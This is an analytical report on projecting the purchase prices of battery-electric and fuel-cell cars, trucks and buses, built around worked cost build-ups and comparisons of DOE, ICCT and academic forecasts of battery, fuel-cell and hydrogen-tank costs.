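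Progress on fuel cells probably carries over partly between cars and trucks, because both use similar membranes, catalysts and plates, but a truck needs a stack that lasts three times as long. A projection could count only trucks in one version and all PEM fuel cells in another. The second version should include other products that use the same stacks, such as generators for data centres, because their sales would add to the doublings of cumulative production.

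### Who is still building fuel cells

These projections depend on a scale-up that has not begun in the United States. The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE, 2025) reported that federal investment would support enough manufacturing for 50,000 fuel-cell trucks a year. That year, the new administration reportedly planned to review awards made after the 2024 election, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the review could affect hydrogen funding. In May 2026, DOE still estimated existing capacity at under 1,000 systems a year.

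Several companies have also left the fuel-cell vehicle market. Nikola, an American maker of fuel-cell trucks, filed for bankruptcy in February 2025. In July, Stellantis cancelled its hydrogen vans shortly before series production was due to start, and said it didn't expect such vehicles to catch on before the end of the decade. In October, General Motors stopped developing its next generation of fuel cells to concentrate on batteries.

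Hyundai and Toyota are still developing fuel-cell trucks. According to Transport Topics' *Manufacturers Strive to Strengthen Hydrogen Fuel Cell Tech*, Hyundai's Xcient trucks have covered more than 8 million miles since their launch in Switzerland. Toyota plans to replace some of the diesel trucks serving its California parts centre with fuel-cell ones, and expects to bring its third-generation system to the United States in or after 2027.

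The case for fuel cells rests partly on jobs that batteries do badly. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Hydrogen and Fuel Cell Technologies Office Multi-Year Program Plan* (2024) argues that fuel cells suit trucks that need long range, high payload and fast refuelling, and that they reduce dependence on lithium. Toyota promotes its new system as modular. A company that sells the same stack for trucks, buses and generators could reach a large volume even if none of those markets is large.

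Gibbons and Kleen use a similar argument to defend 50,000 to 100,000 systems a year as a reasonable output for a single manufacturer. Americans bought about 507,000 medium- and heavy-duty diesel trucks in 2023, so that manufacturer would need sales equivalent to 10% to 20% of the market. This seems very optimistic for 2030, though less so for 2040 if generators sell well. The trucks would also need affordable hydrogen.

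### Hydrogen tanks

A typical hydrogen tank is a plastic liner wrapped in carbon fibre, and the fibre is the largest part of the tank's cost. The amount of fibre needed depends largely on the pressure, which can be up to 700 times that of the atmosphere, and the required safety margin. Makers of aircraft and wind turbines also buy carbon fibre, so even rapid growth in hydrogen trucks might not double the fibre's cumulative production many times. DOE expects the cost of hydrogen storage, like that of fuel cells, to fall more slowly until production grows.

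Burke and colleagues calculate the cost of a tank as

tank cost = price per kg of hydrogen stored × kg needed on level roads × oversize factor × integration factor

The oversize factor allows for hills and accessories. It is smaller than the factor for batteries because a tank doesn't lose capacity with age. Burke and colleagues' formulas include the tank in "fuel cell system cost", but their prices per kW exclude it, so a reader could easily leave out the tank's cost or count it twice.

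A cost floor works well for projecting the cost of hydrogen tanks. Suppose a tank costs $800 per kg of hydrogen it can hold, including $480 of carbon fibre. If the fibre stays at that price and everything else gets 20% cheaper with each of five doublings of cumulative production, the other $320 falls to $105. The tank then costs $585 per kg, only 27% less. This lowers the cost of the 4.8 kg tank in DOE's midsize car from about $3,800 to $2,800, and that of the 59.8 kg of storage in its long-haul truck from $47,800 to $35,000.

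At $78 per kW, that truck's 183 kW fuel cell would cost $14,300, so the tank would cost more than twice as much. A 10% error in the tank price would change the truck's cost more than a 20% error in the fuel-cell price, although studies usually focus far more on the fuel cell.

A more efficient fuel cell also allows a smaller tank. DOE's truck design has a peak efficiency of 64.5% when new, and the target for 2030 is 68%. If the same improvement applied to all driving, the long-haul truck could carry about 3 kg less hydrogen, saving roughly $2,500 on the tank at $800 per kg of storage capacity.

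### Past targets and forecasts

Battery forecasts have usually been too high, while fuel-cell forecasts have tended to be too low:

| Forecast or target | $ per kW | Later estimate, $ per kW |
|---|---|---|
| DOE target for cars in 2020 | 40 | 76 |
| DOE projection made in 2020 for trucks in 2025 | 71 | about 135 |
| DOE projection made in 2021 for trucks in 2025 | 129 | about 135 |
| Burke and colleagues' base case for 2025 | 193 | 282 |
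| Burke and colleagues' high-cost case for 2025 | 240 | 282 |

The DOE figures are for mass production and are in 2016 dollars, while the later truck estimates are for 2024 technology. The comparison favors the forecasters because even the later estimates come from a cost model rather than from sales. According to Burke and colleagues, Ballard, which sells fuel cells, expected its low-volume systems to cost $900 per kW in 2025. It attributed this cost to durability and the high average power of heavy vehicles.

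Durability probably also explains DOE's largest revision, which raised its estimate for mass-produced truck systems from $84 per kW (U.S. Department of Energy, 2020) to $185 a year later (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021). The car estimate rose from $46 to $76 at the same time, mainly because DOE had started to count the cost of making the system last. DOE also lowered the assumed production volume from 500,000 to 100,000 systems a year.

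National plans failed mainly on the number of vehicles. According to APC's *Behind the scenes*, Japan aimed for 200,000 fuel-cell vehicles and a cost of $45 per kW by 2025, but fell far short of the vehicle target. Toyota sold about 3,000 Mirais worldwide in 2018, and Hyundai made at least a similar number of Nexos in 2019. At that combined rate, 200,000 vehicles would take over 30 years. For 2040, Japan plans for $18 per kW and 3 to 6 million vehicles on the road. IEA Advanced Fuel Cells, an international research programme, reports that Europe's hydrogen industry expected sales of 750,000 fuel-cell cars and vans a year by 2030.

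Recent estimates of vehicle costs have also risen. Between its 2022 and 2025 analyses, DOE raised its estimate of the extra purchase cost of a midsize fuel-cell car over a petrol one from $15,600 to $21,700, in 2024 dollars. Its estimate for the battery-electric version rose by only $800, to $9,600.

Fuel-cell cost forecasts haven't always been too optimistic. In 2010, Schoots and colleagues calculated that an 80 kW system could eventually cost as little as €95 per kW in 2005 euros, or roughly $145 in 2016 dollars. DOE's current estimate for cars is about half that, but it assumes a hypothetical factory.

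Because the missed targets depended heavily on sales, a projection should state the yearly production volume behind its 2040 cost. If the largest factory makes only 5,000 truck systems a year by then and the technology improves by 2% a year, DOE's model implies a cost of about $147 per kW. At that rate, a 275 kW system would cost about $19,000 more than at $78 per kW.

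## Building up the purchase price of a car

The easiest way to estimate the price of an electric or fuel-cell car is to start from a petrol car of the same size. The analyst swaps the petrol parts for electric ones and applies a mark-up:

price = (glider + motor and electronics + battery, or fuel cell and tank) × mark-up

The glider is everything that all versions of the car share, such as the body, seats and wheels. Its cost cancels out when the versions are compared, so an error in estimating it has little effect on the comparison. The battery, the fuel cell and the mark-up need to be estimated more carefully.

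### From range to component sizes

DOE first sets the motor's power to meet performance requirements. Its light-duty designs must climb a 6% grade at 65 mph and reach 60 mph within a set time, nine seconds for a compact car and seven for a pickup. In a fuel-cell car, the fuel cell supplies about 70% of peak power and a small battery supplies the rest, so the 98 kW fuel cell in DOE's midsize car implies a peak of about 140 kW.

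In a battery-electric car, range fixes the size of the battery:

pack size = range × energy use per mile × charging efficiency ÷ usable share of the pack

*Assessment of Light-Duty Electric Vehicle Costs and Consumer Benefits* (Slowik, Isenstadt and colleagues, 2022), a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), gives typical values. Its 2022 car with a 300-mile range draws 0.29 kWh per mile from the socket. About 93% of that reaches the battery, and the driver can use 92% of the pack's capacity, so the car needs a pack of 300 × 0.29 × 0.93 ÷ 0.92 = 88 kWh.

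They expect lighter bodies, better tyres and lower drag to cut energy use to 0.22 kWh per mile by 2030, which shrinks the pack to 64 kWh. The battery would then cost 27% less even if the price per kWh stayed the same. This assumption is demanding because the average car of 2030 would have to use less energy than the best cars of 2022. DOE's figure of 77 kWh for the same range in 2025 is about halfway between the original pack size and 64 kWh.

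### Two cars, today and in 2040

The worked cars below use DOE's midsize designs with a 300-mile range, and all costs are in 2026 dollars. The inputs are:

- **Petrol car:** DOE's price of $26,774 in 2024 dollars, or about $28,100 now. Slowik and colleagues put the engine, transmission and related parts at $6,433 in 2020 dollars, or about $8,000 now.
- **Battery:** 77 kWh at $104 per kWh today, and 64 kWh at $60 in 2040. After three doublings, a 20% learning rate gives $53 if it applies to the whole pack and $66 if it applies only to the cells, and $60 is near the middle.
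- **Fuel cell:** 98 kW at $220 per kW today, which is the 2017 Mirai's estimated cost after inflation, and $60 in 2040. Reaching $60 would take a factory making 100,000 systems a year and technology that improves by 3.6% a year.
- **Tank:** 4.8 kg at $800 per kg today and $585 in 2040.
- **Motor and electronics:** the itemised list in Slowik and colleagues, with their 2030 costs standing in for 2040. The fuel-cell car has no charger.
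- **Small battery in the fuel-cell car:** an assumed $1,000 today and $600 in 2040.

| US$ | Petrol | BEV 2026 | BEV 2040 | FCEV 2026 | FCEV 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glider, with assembly | 10,700 | 10,700 | 10,700 | 10,700 | 10,700 |
| Petrol engine and related parts | 8,000 | – | – | – | – |
| Motor and electronics | – | 4,200 | 3,600 | 3,400 | 2,900 |
| Battery | – | 8,000 | 3,800 | 1,000 | 600 |
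| Fuel-cell system | – | – | – | 21,600 | 5,900 |
| Hydrogen tank | – | – | – | 3,800 | 2,800 |
| Manufacturing cost | 18,700 | 22,900 | 18,100 | 40,500 | 22,900 |
| Price, at 1.5 times cost | 28,100 | 34,400 | 27,200 | 60,800 | 34,400 |
| Difference from petrol | – | +6,300 | −900 | +32,700 | +6,300 |

The battery-electric car costs $6,300 more than the petrol car today but slightly less in 2040. The fuel-cell car also gets much cheaper, but in 2040 it still costs as much as the battery-electric car does today.

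The figure for today's fuel-cell car depends almost entirely on production volume. If fuel-cell systems cost roughly $100 per kW, as DOE's model estimates for production of 100,000 systems a year, the car would cost $15,000 more than the petrol one instead of $32,700 more. DOE estimates the difference at about $22,800 in 2026 dollars.

DOE's midsize battery-electric car costs $9,600 more than the petrol version at retail, or $6,400 more before the mark-up. Its battery costs $9,929, so the other electric parts must cost about $3,500 less than the petrol parts they replace. This is close to the table, where they cost $3,800 less.

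### How range and size change the answer

With the pack sizes that Slowik and colleagues expect for 2030, a 200-mile version of the 2040 car needs a 38 kWh pack and costs $3,200 less than the petrol car. A 400-mile version needs a 94 kWh pack and costs $1,900 more. The pack grows faster than the range because a larger pack makes the car heavier. A forecast that electric cars will be cheaper than petrol ones by a given year is therefore of little use unless it states the range.

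Extra range is cheaper in a fuel-cell car than in a battery-electric one. Going from 300 to 400 miles means storing about 1.6 kg more hydrogen, which adds $1,400 to the 2040 price, while the larger battery adds $2,700. But at 300 miles the fuel-cell car is $7,200 more expensive, and saving $1,300 per extra 100 miles won't close that gap at any range a buyer is likely to want.

DOE's 2025 estimates show the effect of vehicle size. All have a 300-mile range, and prices are in 2024 dollars:

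| Vehicle | Petrol price | Extra for BEV | Extra for FCEV | Battery, kWh | Fuel cell, kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact car | $25,742 | $7,900 | $17,100 | 72 | 77 |
| Midsize car | $26,774 | $9,600 | $21,700 | 77 | 98 |
| Midsize SUV | $30,347 | $11,000 | $26,400 | 86 | 114 |
| Pickup | $32,424 | $18,800 | $36,300 | 120 | 159 |

The electric pickup's premium is nearly twice the midsize car's, and the larger battery accounts for almost 90% of the difference. The SUV's premium is probably too low for a 300-mile range. The SUV needed 98 kWh in DOE's simulation, but DOE used 86 kWh in its cost calculation to match what was on the market. Pricing 98 kWh would add about $2,300 to the premium.

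### Break-even prices for batteries and fuel cells

An electric or fuel-cell car reaches purchase price parity when it costs no more to buy than a comparable petrol car. In *Projections of the Costs of Light-Duty Battery-Electric and Fuel Cell Vehicles*, Burke, Zhao and Fulton (2024) conclude that battery-electric cars will reach parity by 2040 if battery packs fall to $84 per kWh, with cells at $70. They think fuel-cell cars will have difficulty reaching it before 2040 unless the fuel cell costs about $40 per kW, which would require producing more than 500,000 units.

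The $84 figure is a condition rather than a forecast. *Vehicle Choice Modeling for Light-, Medium-, and Heavy-Duty Zero-Emission Vehicles in California* (Burke, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) assumed base-case battery pack prices of $85 in 2030 and $60 in 2040. Its 300-mile midsize electric car cost $26,800 in 2030, almost the same as the $26,500 petrol car, and $24,300 in 2040. If battery prices fall as assumed, the electric car will reach price parity around 2030.

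How close $84 is depends on where the carmaker buys its batteries. The last column assumes that every price falls by 20% with each doubling of world production:

| 2026 average | US$ per kWh | Fall needed to reach $84 | Approximate year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, all packs | 88 | 5% | 2027 |
| World, battery-electric vehicle packs | 104 | 19% | 2029 |
| Europe, all packs | 130 | 35% | 2033 |
| North America, all packs | 145 | 42% | 2035 |

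The regional averages Kothari reports include stationary storage, so they are only a rough guide to car batteries. At a 14% learning rate, North America wouldn't reach $84 until about 2040. If the $84 is in 2023 dollars, it equals about $91 today, and the average Chinese pack already costs less than that.

The car in the worked example breaks even at a much lower battery price. In 2040 its motor and electronics cost $4,400 less than the petrol parts they replace, so the battery can cost at most $4,400 if the car is to match the petrol car's price. That is $69 per kWh for a 64 kWh pack and $57 per kWh for a 77 kWh pack.

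The mark-up probably explains most of the difference from $84. A uniform mark-up changes the size of the price gap but not the date of parity, because it multiplies the cost of both cars. But Burke and colleagues' 2023 report adds no general mark-up to the battery, only an integration factor that falls to 1.05 by 2040. The report justifies this by describing the component costs as retail costs, but its battery table lists the same figures as costs to carmakers. If the table is right, the carmaker sells the battery for 5% more than it paid, whereas it earned a full margin on the petrol engine that the battery replaces. On this basis, the car in the worked example, with a 77 kWh pack, breaks even at $82.

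The same change raises the break-even price for the fuel cell from $17 to about $40 per kW. The match with the published figure is probably partly luck. In the 2023 report, the midsize fuel-cell car still costs $36,200 in 2040, $9,700 more than the petrol car, even with the fuel cell at $45 per kW. Lowering that to $40 would save only about $500 on a 98 kW system. It therefore seems safer to treat $40 as necessary for parity but not sufficient. The 2023 report is also inconsistent about timing. According to its text, fuel-cell cars reach near equality with petrol cars from 2030, but in its table the fuel-cell car is $16,000 more expensive.

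### Why DOE and the ICCT disagree

Slowik and colleagues projected much earlier parity than DOE's numbers suggest. For cars, crossovers and SUVs, they expected it in 2024 with a 150-mile range, 2028 with 300 miles and 2030 with 400 miles. They expected pickups to reach it in 2029 with 300 miles and 2033 with 400. But in January 2025 DOE still estimated that a 300-mile midsize car cost $9,600 more than its petrol equivalent.

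ICCT and DOE disagree partly because ICCT's earliest parity dates are for cars with ranges that DOE didn't model. For a 300-mile car, neither projects parity in 2025.

Battery prices explain less of the difference in car prices than they seem to. DOE's battery price is $128–133 per kWh in 2024 dollars. Slowik and colleagues assumed $105 for 2025, which is about $127 in 2024 dollars if their battery prices, like their car prices, are in 2020 dollars. Their 2025 battery would also be close in size to DOE's 77 kWh. The main difference is after 2025, when Slowik and colleagues have the price falling 7% a year to $74 in 2030, while DOE made no projection.

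The mark-up matters more. With DOE's factor of 1.5, an extra $1,000 of battery cost adds $1,500 to the price. Slowik and colleagues charge each car a fixed sum for research, administration and depreciation, then add an average of 22% of manufacturing cost for profit and dealers, so the same $1,000 adds only about $1,220. Using their method for DOE's midsize car would cut the premium from $9,600 to $7,800.

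There is a good argument for the fixed charge, because a carmaker doesn't need more administrators when it buys a more expensive battery. But the more expensive battery ties up more capital and adds warranty risk, so the right figure is probably between the two. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose inputs Burke and colleagues list beside their own, goes further than DOE, with multipliers of about 1.7 for electric cars and 1.6 for petrol ones. Its 300-mile electric car still costs $33,200 in 2040, against $26,400 for the petrol car.

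Converting each study into a break-even pack price makes them easier to compare:

| Basis | Break-even pack price, 2026 dollars per kWh |
|---|---|
| DOE's midsize car, with other parts at 2025 costs | 48 |
| Worked car for 2040, with 77 or 64 kWh | 57 or 69 |
| Burke and colleagues (2024) | 84, or 91 if in 2023 dollars |
| Slowik and colleagues, 300-mile car in 2028 | about 105 |

DOE's figure implies that even if batteries met its target of $75 per kWh, its midsize electric car would still cost $3,400 more than the petrol version unless the motor, the electronics or the size of the battery also improved.

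Slowik and colleagues reach $105 per kWh by making three assumptions that are not in the worked example, each worth roughly $10 to $20. They assume that electric cars become cheaper to assemble, that research costs per electric car fall as sales grow, and that fuel economy rules make petrol cars more expensive. The last assumption now looks doubtful in the United States, which has rolled back those rules. The assembly saving is more plausible, though it depends on carmakers designing electric cars from scratch instead of adapting petrol models.

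In a slower scenario, battery prices fall by about 4% a year instead of 7%, and parity comes about one year later for a 250-mile car and two to four years later for a 350-mile one.

### Why showroom prices differ

DOE chose not to compare cars on sale because models differ in too many other ways and manufacturers keep changing their incentives. The American averages show the problem. Twin Cities News Talk's *New Vehicle Prices Hit Record High In October* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the average new electric vehicle cost $56,220 and the average new vehicle of any kind cost $51,109. That gap of about $5,100 is less than half the $11,000 it would be for the midsize car in the worked example, with a battery at the North American price of $145.

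The build-up may still be right, because the two averages cover different mixes of vehicles. *Average New Car Price Hits New Record High* (Woodard, 2026) reports average prices of $28,000 for compact cars and $67,912 for full-size trucks. Moving a tenth of all sales from the first group to the second would raise the overall average by $4,000, nearly as much as the electric premium. The effect of mix is even clearer for plug-in hybrids, which averaged $66,355 that month, $21,500 more than ordinary hybrids, according to *New vehicle affordability squeezed* (Revell, 2026). In DOE's build-up, a plug-in hybrid costs only $7,000 to $9,000 more than a petrol vehicle of the same type, so most of the gap must come from which models carmakers offer as plug-in hybrids.

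Prices also change when margins do, even if costs stay the same. Lewis (2026), in *EVs cost less than a year ago, but September brought a setback*, reports that American electric car prices rose in September 2026 as discounts shrank to their lowest level of the year, although the price gap with petrol cars was still smaller than a year earlier. Tariffs and subsidies have a similar effect. DOE and Slowik and colleagues leave out tax credits and rebates, so an analyst has to remove their effect from showroom prices before comparing those prices with either study's estimates.

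In Europe, regulation affects margins. The IEA found that battery-electric cars still cost more than conventional ones in most regions in 2024. According to the IEA, European carmakers changed their pricing and introduced cheaper electric models in 2025 to meet tighter CO2 limits, and electric car sales in Europe rose 30%. A carmaker facing such a limit may accept a loss on an electric car because the sale lets it keep selling petrol ones. In that case, relaxing the rules would reverse some of the fall in price.

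Imports from China are also lowering prices. The IEA (2026) credits them with bringing battery-electric cars to price parity in Mexico and narrowing the gap in some European countries. More discounts may follow. According to the IEA, over a million of the electric cars China exported in the past 18 months had not yet been registered abroad. Some were still at sea, but dealers will have to find buyers for the rest.

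China is the best evidence that price parity is achievable. The IEA reports that 70% of the battery-electric cars sold there in 2025 cost less than the average conventional car. This overstates the case a little, because a small electric car can be cheaper than the average petrol car without being cheaper than a small petrol car. But BloombergNEF also finds price parity in almost all Chinese vehicle segments, which is closer to a like-for-like comparison. It considers expensive batteries a big part of why electric cars still cost more in North America and Europe.

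Cheap batteries can't be the whole explanation, because even with a pack at China's $88 per kWh, the worked car would cost $4,500 more than its petrol equivalent. Chinese carmakers must also be keeping prices down in other ways, perhaps through smaller batteries, cheaper motors and electronics, or thinner margins. The break-even prices of $84 and above therefore deserve more weight than DOE's $48 in projections for markets open to Chinese cars. For the United States, where tariffs keep most of those cars out, a figure nearer the worked car's $57–69 seems more prudent.

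## Building up the purchase price of a truck or bus

The calculation for a truck or bus works like the one for a car, but starts from a diesel vehicle. The inputs are harder to choose because a truck uses most of its battery's charge every working day, most manufacturers buy truck batteries in small numbers, and trucks range from delivery vans to tractors hauling trailers 500 miles.

### How a truck uses its battery

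Burke and colleagues compare the battery of a small electric car, the Chevrolet Bolt, with one for a short-haul tractor. Both can use the same cells, but the car needs 288 and the tractor about 2,500. The car travels 12,000 miles a year, which takes the equivalent of about 50 full discharges. A tractor travelling 85,000 miles a year needs the equivalent of about 360 full discharges. For their cost calculations, they assume the tractor travels only 45,000 miles a year, which takes about 190.

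Battery weight also matters more in a truck, because the law limits how much a loaded truck can weigh and a heavy battery can displace cargo. Burke and colleagues assume that packs store 150 watt-hours per kilogram in 2020 and 250 in 2030, which would cut the weight of a 500 kWh pack from 3.3 tonnes to 2 tonnes.

*Purchase costs of zero-emission trucks in the United States*, an ICCT study by Xie, Basma and Rodríguez (2023), lists reasons why truck packs cost more per kWh than car packs. Truck packs must withstand conditions such as vibration, extreme temperatures and high mileage. Production runs are also small, so truck makers buy too few cells to get low prices and spread the cost of designing and testing each pack over few vehicles.

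Those runs are still tiny in the United States. Buyers there registered 2,375 zero-emission trucks and buses in 2025, 0.52% of the market and 15.5% fewer than in 2024, according to REGlobal's *Zero-emission bus and truck market in US*. World sales of zero-emission trucks reached 89,000 in the first half of 2025, with more than 90% of them in China, according to Smart Freight Centre's *Transition to Cleaner Road Freight Accelerates with Surge in Zero-Emission Truck Adoption*. As recently as 2020, before Chinese truck sales rose sharply, buses made up 80% of zero-emission sales of medium and heavy vehicles, according to ICCT's *An overview of the global zero-emission medium- and heavy-duty vehicle market* (2026).

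*Delivering Affordability* (Busch, Basma and colleagues, 2025) quotes BloombergNEF's view that the premium that truck makers pay for batteries is disappearing. The 2026 survey doesn't support this for markets outside China. Truck and bus packs in those markets still averaged $207 per kWh, far above the average for all packs in Europe or North America. More production could reduce the premium. Busch and colleagues describe a factory in Mississippi, due to open in 2027, that would make 21 GWh of LFP cells a year for trucks. That is enough for about 40,000 trucks with 500 kWh packs, so the factory will need far more customers than the American market now has.

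### Oversizing the pack

Multiplying energy use by range gives a battery that can cover the distance when new, on a flat road. Burke and colleagues make it larger for three reasons:

- Hills, traffic and driving conditions can change energy use by 20–30%, and cold weather by more.
- A battery normally counts as worn out once it has lost 20% of its capacity. Keeping the full range until then takes 1/0.8, or 1.25, times the capacity.
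- Draining a battery completely shortens its life. Leaving a fifth of it unused takes another factor of 1.25.

Together these three effects could double the size of the pack. Burke and colleagues allow a factor of about 1.2 for each, for a product of 1.73, but they use 1.6 because the effects overlap. After 2030 they use 1.5.

This choice is cautious because a fleet could instead move older trucks to shorter routes, as Burke and colleagues acknowledge. Xie and colleagues give their short-haul tractor a battery of about 410 kWh in 2030 (their table prints 41, an obvious misprint), enough to drive 197 miles from full to empty. With a factor of 1.6, the same battery would count as having a range of only 123 miles.

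### A worked short-haul truck

The cost of the installed battery is

battery cost = kWh per mile × range × oversize factor × price per kWh × integration factor

The short-haul tractor uses 2.1 kWh per mile and needs a range of 150 miles, so it requires a 315 kWh battery, or 504 kWh after oversizing. In their base case, Burke and colleagues expect truck makers to pay $225 per kWh for batteries in 2020, $175 in 2025, $100 in 2030, $85 in 2035 and $70 in 2040. At $100 per kWh, and with the integration factor of 1.5 in their battery table, the battery adds $75,600 to the truck's price in 2030.

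For 2040, the oversize factor of 1.5 gives a battery pack of about 473 kWh. At $70 per kWh, the pack adds $46,300 to the purchase price if its cost is multiplied by the 1.4 in the battery table, but $36,400 if it is multiplied by the 1.1 in the text.

Burke and colleagues' published truck prices match the lower factors. Factors of 1.2 in 2030 and 1.1 in 2040 reproduce the prices of their Class 7 box truck, a large delivery truck, to the dollar. The short-haul tractor's 2030 price also fits a factor of 1.2, since it changes by $30,000 between their low and high battery cases. The battery therefore accounts for about $60,500 of the tractor's published $160,000 price, not $75,600.

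Repeating the 2030 calculation with 2026 battery prices shows how much the region matters:

| Price per kWh | Battery with factor 1.2 | Battery with factor 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $100, base case for 2030 | $60,500 | $75,600 |
| $107, China in 2026 | $64,700 | $80,900 |
| $207, elsewhere in 2026 | $125,200 | $156,500 |

Chinese truck makers already pay about what Burke and colleagues projected for 2030, and slightly less after adjusting for inflation. Truck makers elsewhere pay more than the study's base case for 2025.

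The gap could also determine whether the electric truck is cheaper to buy than the diesel version in 2040. If both regional prices fall by 20% with each of three doublings, they reach $55 and $106. At those prices, instead of $70, the 2040 electric truck would cost about $118,000 with Chinese batteries and $145,000 with others, ignoring inflation. Burke and colleagues expect the diesel version to cost $130,000.

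### Batteries against fuel cells

For 2030, Burke and colleagues expected the fuel-cell version to be cheaper to buy than the battery-electric one in seven of the ten vehicle types in their main comparison. The journal version, Burke, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Projections of the Costs of Medium- And Heavy-Duty Battery-Electric and Fuel Cell*, also expects both kinds of truck to be competitively priced against diesel by then. The Class 7 box truck with a range of 150 miles shows where the prices come from:

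| US$ | BEV 2030 | FCEV 2030 | BEV 2040 | FCEV 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glider | 79,000 | 79,000 | 79,000 | 79,000 |
| Motor and electronics | 9,000 | 10,800 | 5,000 | 6,600 |
| Battery | 47,200 | 1,900 | 26,300 | 1,400 |
| Fuel-cell system, 250 kW | – | 35,400 | – | 21,500 |
| Hydrogen tank | – | 5,600 | – | 3,700 |
| Purchase price | 135,200 | 132,700 | 110,300 | 112,200 |
| Diesel version | 110,000 | 110,000 | 115,000 | 115,000 |

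The fuel-cell truck's advantage in 2030 is only $2,500, and it disappears if the fuel cell costs more than $126 per kW, compared with the assumed $118. DOE's model gives $155 even for a factory making 50,000 systems a year. The assumed tank cost is also low, at $400 per kg of hydrogen in 2030 and $300 in 2040. The study's formula applies the integration factor to the tank and the small battery, but the published fuel-cell prices leave it out. This omission changes the price by only $1,500.

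The fuel-cell truck's price advantage over the battery truck is much larger for long-haul trucks. With a 500-mile range, the battery truck costs $291,000 in 2030 and the fuel-cell truck $166,000, compared with $140,000 for diesel. The hydrogen tanks weigh about 1,050 kg, compared with 4,280 kg for the battery. Burke and colleagues estimate that fuel-cell trucks become cheaper to buy than battery trucks at a range of about 200–250 miles.

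The choice of powertrain hardly affects the price of a city bus, because the bus costs $360,000 without one. The projected 2030 prices are $410,000 for a diesel bus, $422,000 for a battery bus and $404,000 for a fuel-cell bus. The battery accounts for about $52,000 of the battery bus's price, so halving the cost of the battery would make the bus only 6% cheaper.

### The ICCT and Energy Innovation estimates

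Xie and colleagues reach a different result, mainly because they expect fuel cells to cost far more. They averaged estimates from eleven sources, giving extra weight to data from suppliers and industry interviews. For 2030, the averages are $123 per kWh for batteries, $301 per kW for fuel cells and $844 per kg for hydrogen tanks, in 2022 dollars. The fuel-cell estimates ranged widely, from $48 to $573 per kW. After 2030, Xie and colleagues assume costs fall by another 20% over ten years.

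The purchase price also includes indirect costs and profit, which by 2030 come to 27% for the battery and most of the truck and 37% for the fuel cell and tank. Electric brakes, steering, heating and other auxiliary equipment add about $34,000 for a tractor, and this cost barely falls over time. The estimate for this equipment is based on a single consultancy's data.

*Fast-Falling Battery Prices Boost Economic Benefits Expected from Heavy-Duty Vehicle Electrification* (Busch, 2024) uses the same trucks and changes only the battery price. Busch works at Energy Innovation, a think tank that supports electrification. The paper takes BloombergNEF's forecast of $85 per kWh in 2030 and $65 in 2035 and extends it with a 17% learning rate to reach $59 in 2040, compared with $97 in the ICCT study.

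| Purchase price, US$ thousand | Diesel | BEV | FCEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short-haul tractor, 2030** | | | |
| Burke and colleagues | 123 | 160 | 144 |
| Xie and colleagues | 153 | 166 | 231 |
| Busch | 153 | 146 | – |
| **Short-haul tractor, 2040** | | | |
| Burke and colleagues | 130 | 126 | 123 |
| Xie and colleagues | 157 | 148 | 196 |
| Busch | 157 | 127 | – |
| **Long-haul tractor, 2030** | | | |
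| Burke and colleagues, 500 miles | 140 | 291 | 166 |
| Xie and colleagues | 175 | 264 | 258 |
| Busch | 175 | 215 | – |
| **Long-haul tractor, 2040** | | | |
| Burke and colleagues, 500 miles | 149 | 205 | 137 |
| Xie and colleagues | 178 | 216 | 217 |
| Busch | 178 | 169 | – |

With the cheaper batteries, four of the five truck types Busch examined cost less to buy than their diesel equivalents by 2030, and the fifth, the long-haul tractor, does by 2040. But $85 in 2022 dollars is about $96 today, and truck makers outside China would need their battery prices to fall by more than half in four years to reach that price. The ICCT's $123, or about $138 today, requires a fall of a third, which seems a safer assumption for an American truck in 2030.

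The long-haul results depend heavily on battery size. The difference between Burke and colleagues' low and high cases implies a pack of roughly 1,500 kWh in 2030. Xie and colleagues use 990 kWh, enough for about 485 miles with no reserve. Putting that smaller pack into Burke and colleagues' battery-electric truck lowers its price from $291,000 to about $230,000. Burke and colleagues' fuel-cell truck, which seems to have a 300 kW system and about 50 kg of hydrogen storage, would cost around $254,000 at the ICCT's component prices. The smaller pack therefore makes the battery-electric truck cheaper than the fuel-cell truck instead of more expensive, without any change in battery prices.

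### Pooling published forecasts

Another way to check these inputs is to combine many forecasts statistically. One such analysis covers 1,104 estimates of battery costs from 200 sources and 424 estimates of fuel-cell costs from 83 sources. It converts them all to the price a truck maker would pay, in 2020 euros, by adding 35% to manufacturing costs for the supplier's margin and doubling the cost of fuel cells designed for cars. For car batteries, it adds an allowance of about 80% in 2020, falling to 50% in 2030 and 20% in 2050. It then uses a regression to estimate how prices change over time, giving more weight to recent sources.

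In forecasts from industry and market analysts, truck batteries fall from about €275 per kWh in 2020 to €140 in 2030 and €70 in 2050. Academic papers give €310, €180 and €100. For fuel cells, the academics are the optimists:

| Price falls to | Industry forecasts | Academic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Battery, €150 per kWh | 2028 | 2032 |
| Battery, €100 per kWh | 2039 | 2049 |
| Fuel cell, €150 per kW | 2035 | 2027 |
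| Fuel cell, €100 per kW | 2045 | 2040 |

The costs of other parts change less. Motors fall from €42 to €30 per kW between 2020 and 2050, while power electronics stay at about €50. Compressed-hydrogen tanks fall from roughly €800 to €370 per kg.

The analysis treats about €150 per kWh as a typical breakthrough price for batteries, though individual studies put it between €100 and €200. For fuel cells, €100 per kW is close to official targets. These thresholds mostly concern the cost of owning a truck, so a battery or fuel-cell truck may still cost more to buy than a diesel when prices reach them.

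The forecast dates for batteries already look too late. In 2026 dollars, €150 is roughly $215, so even the $207 average outside China is below that level, two years before the industry date. China's $107 is well below the equivalent of €100. Academic battery forecasts have also been less accurate than industry ones and were repeatedly revised down. This is a reason to prefer the industry dates for fuel cells too, though there are fewer industry forecasts for them.

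The analysis also calculates learning rates of 16–19% for batteries and 14–26% for fuel cells, but these aren't independent evidence for the forecast prices. They come from matching those prices to an assumed sales curve, in which nearly all new trucks in Europe and North America are zero-emission by the 2040s. The calculation for each technology assumes it captures that whole market, which can't be true of both. Under the industry forecasts, fuel cells would reach €100/kW after 6.8 million systems had been produced, more than two years of all heavy truck production in North America, Europe and China.

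### What trucks cost now

Manufacturers rarely publish truck prices. *Battery electric commercial vehicle pricing in the United States* (Xie and Minjares, 2025) compiles 4,160 of them, mostly from American subsidy programmes and public purchasing records. In 2022 dollars, the median price of an American electric tractor in Class 8, the heaviest weight class, rose by 27% between the 2020 and 2025 model years. In the European Union, the median for comparable tractors fell by 32%.

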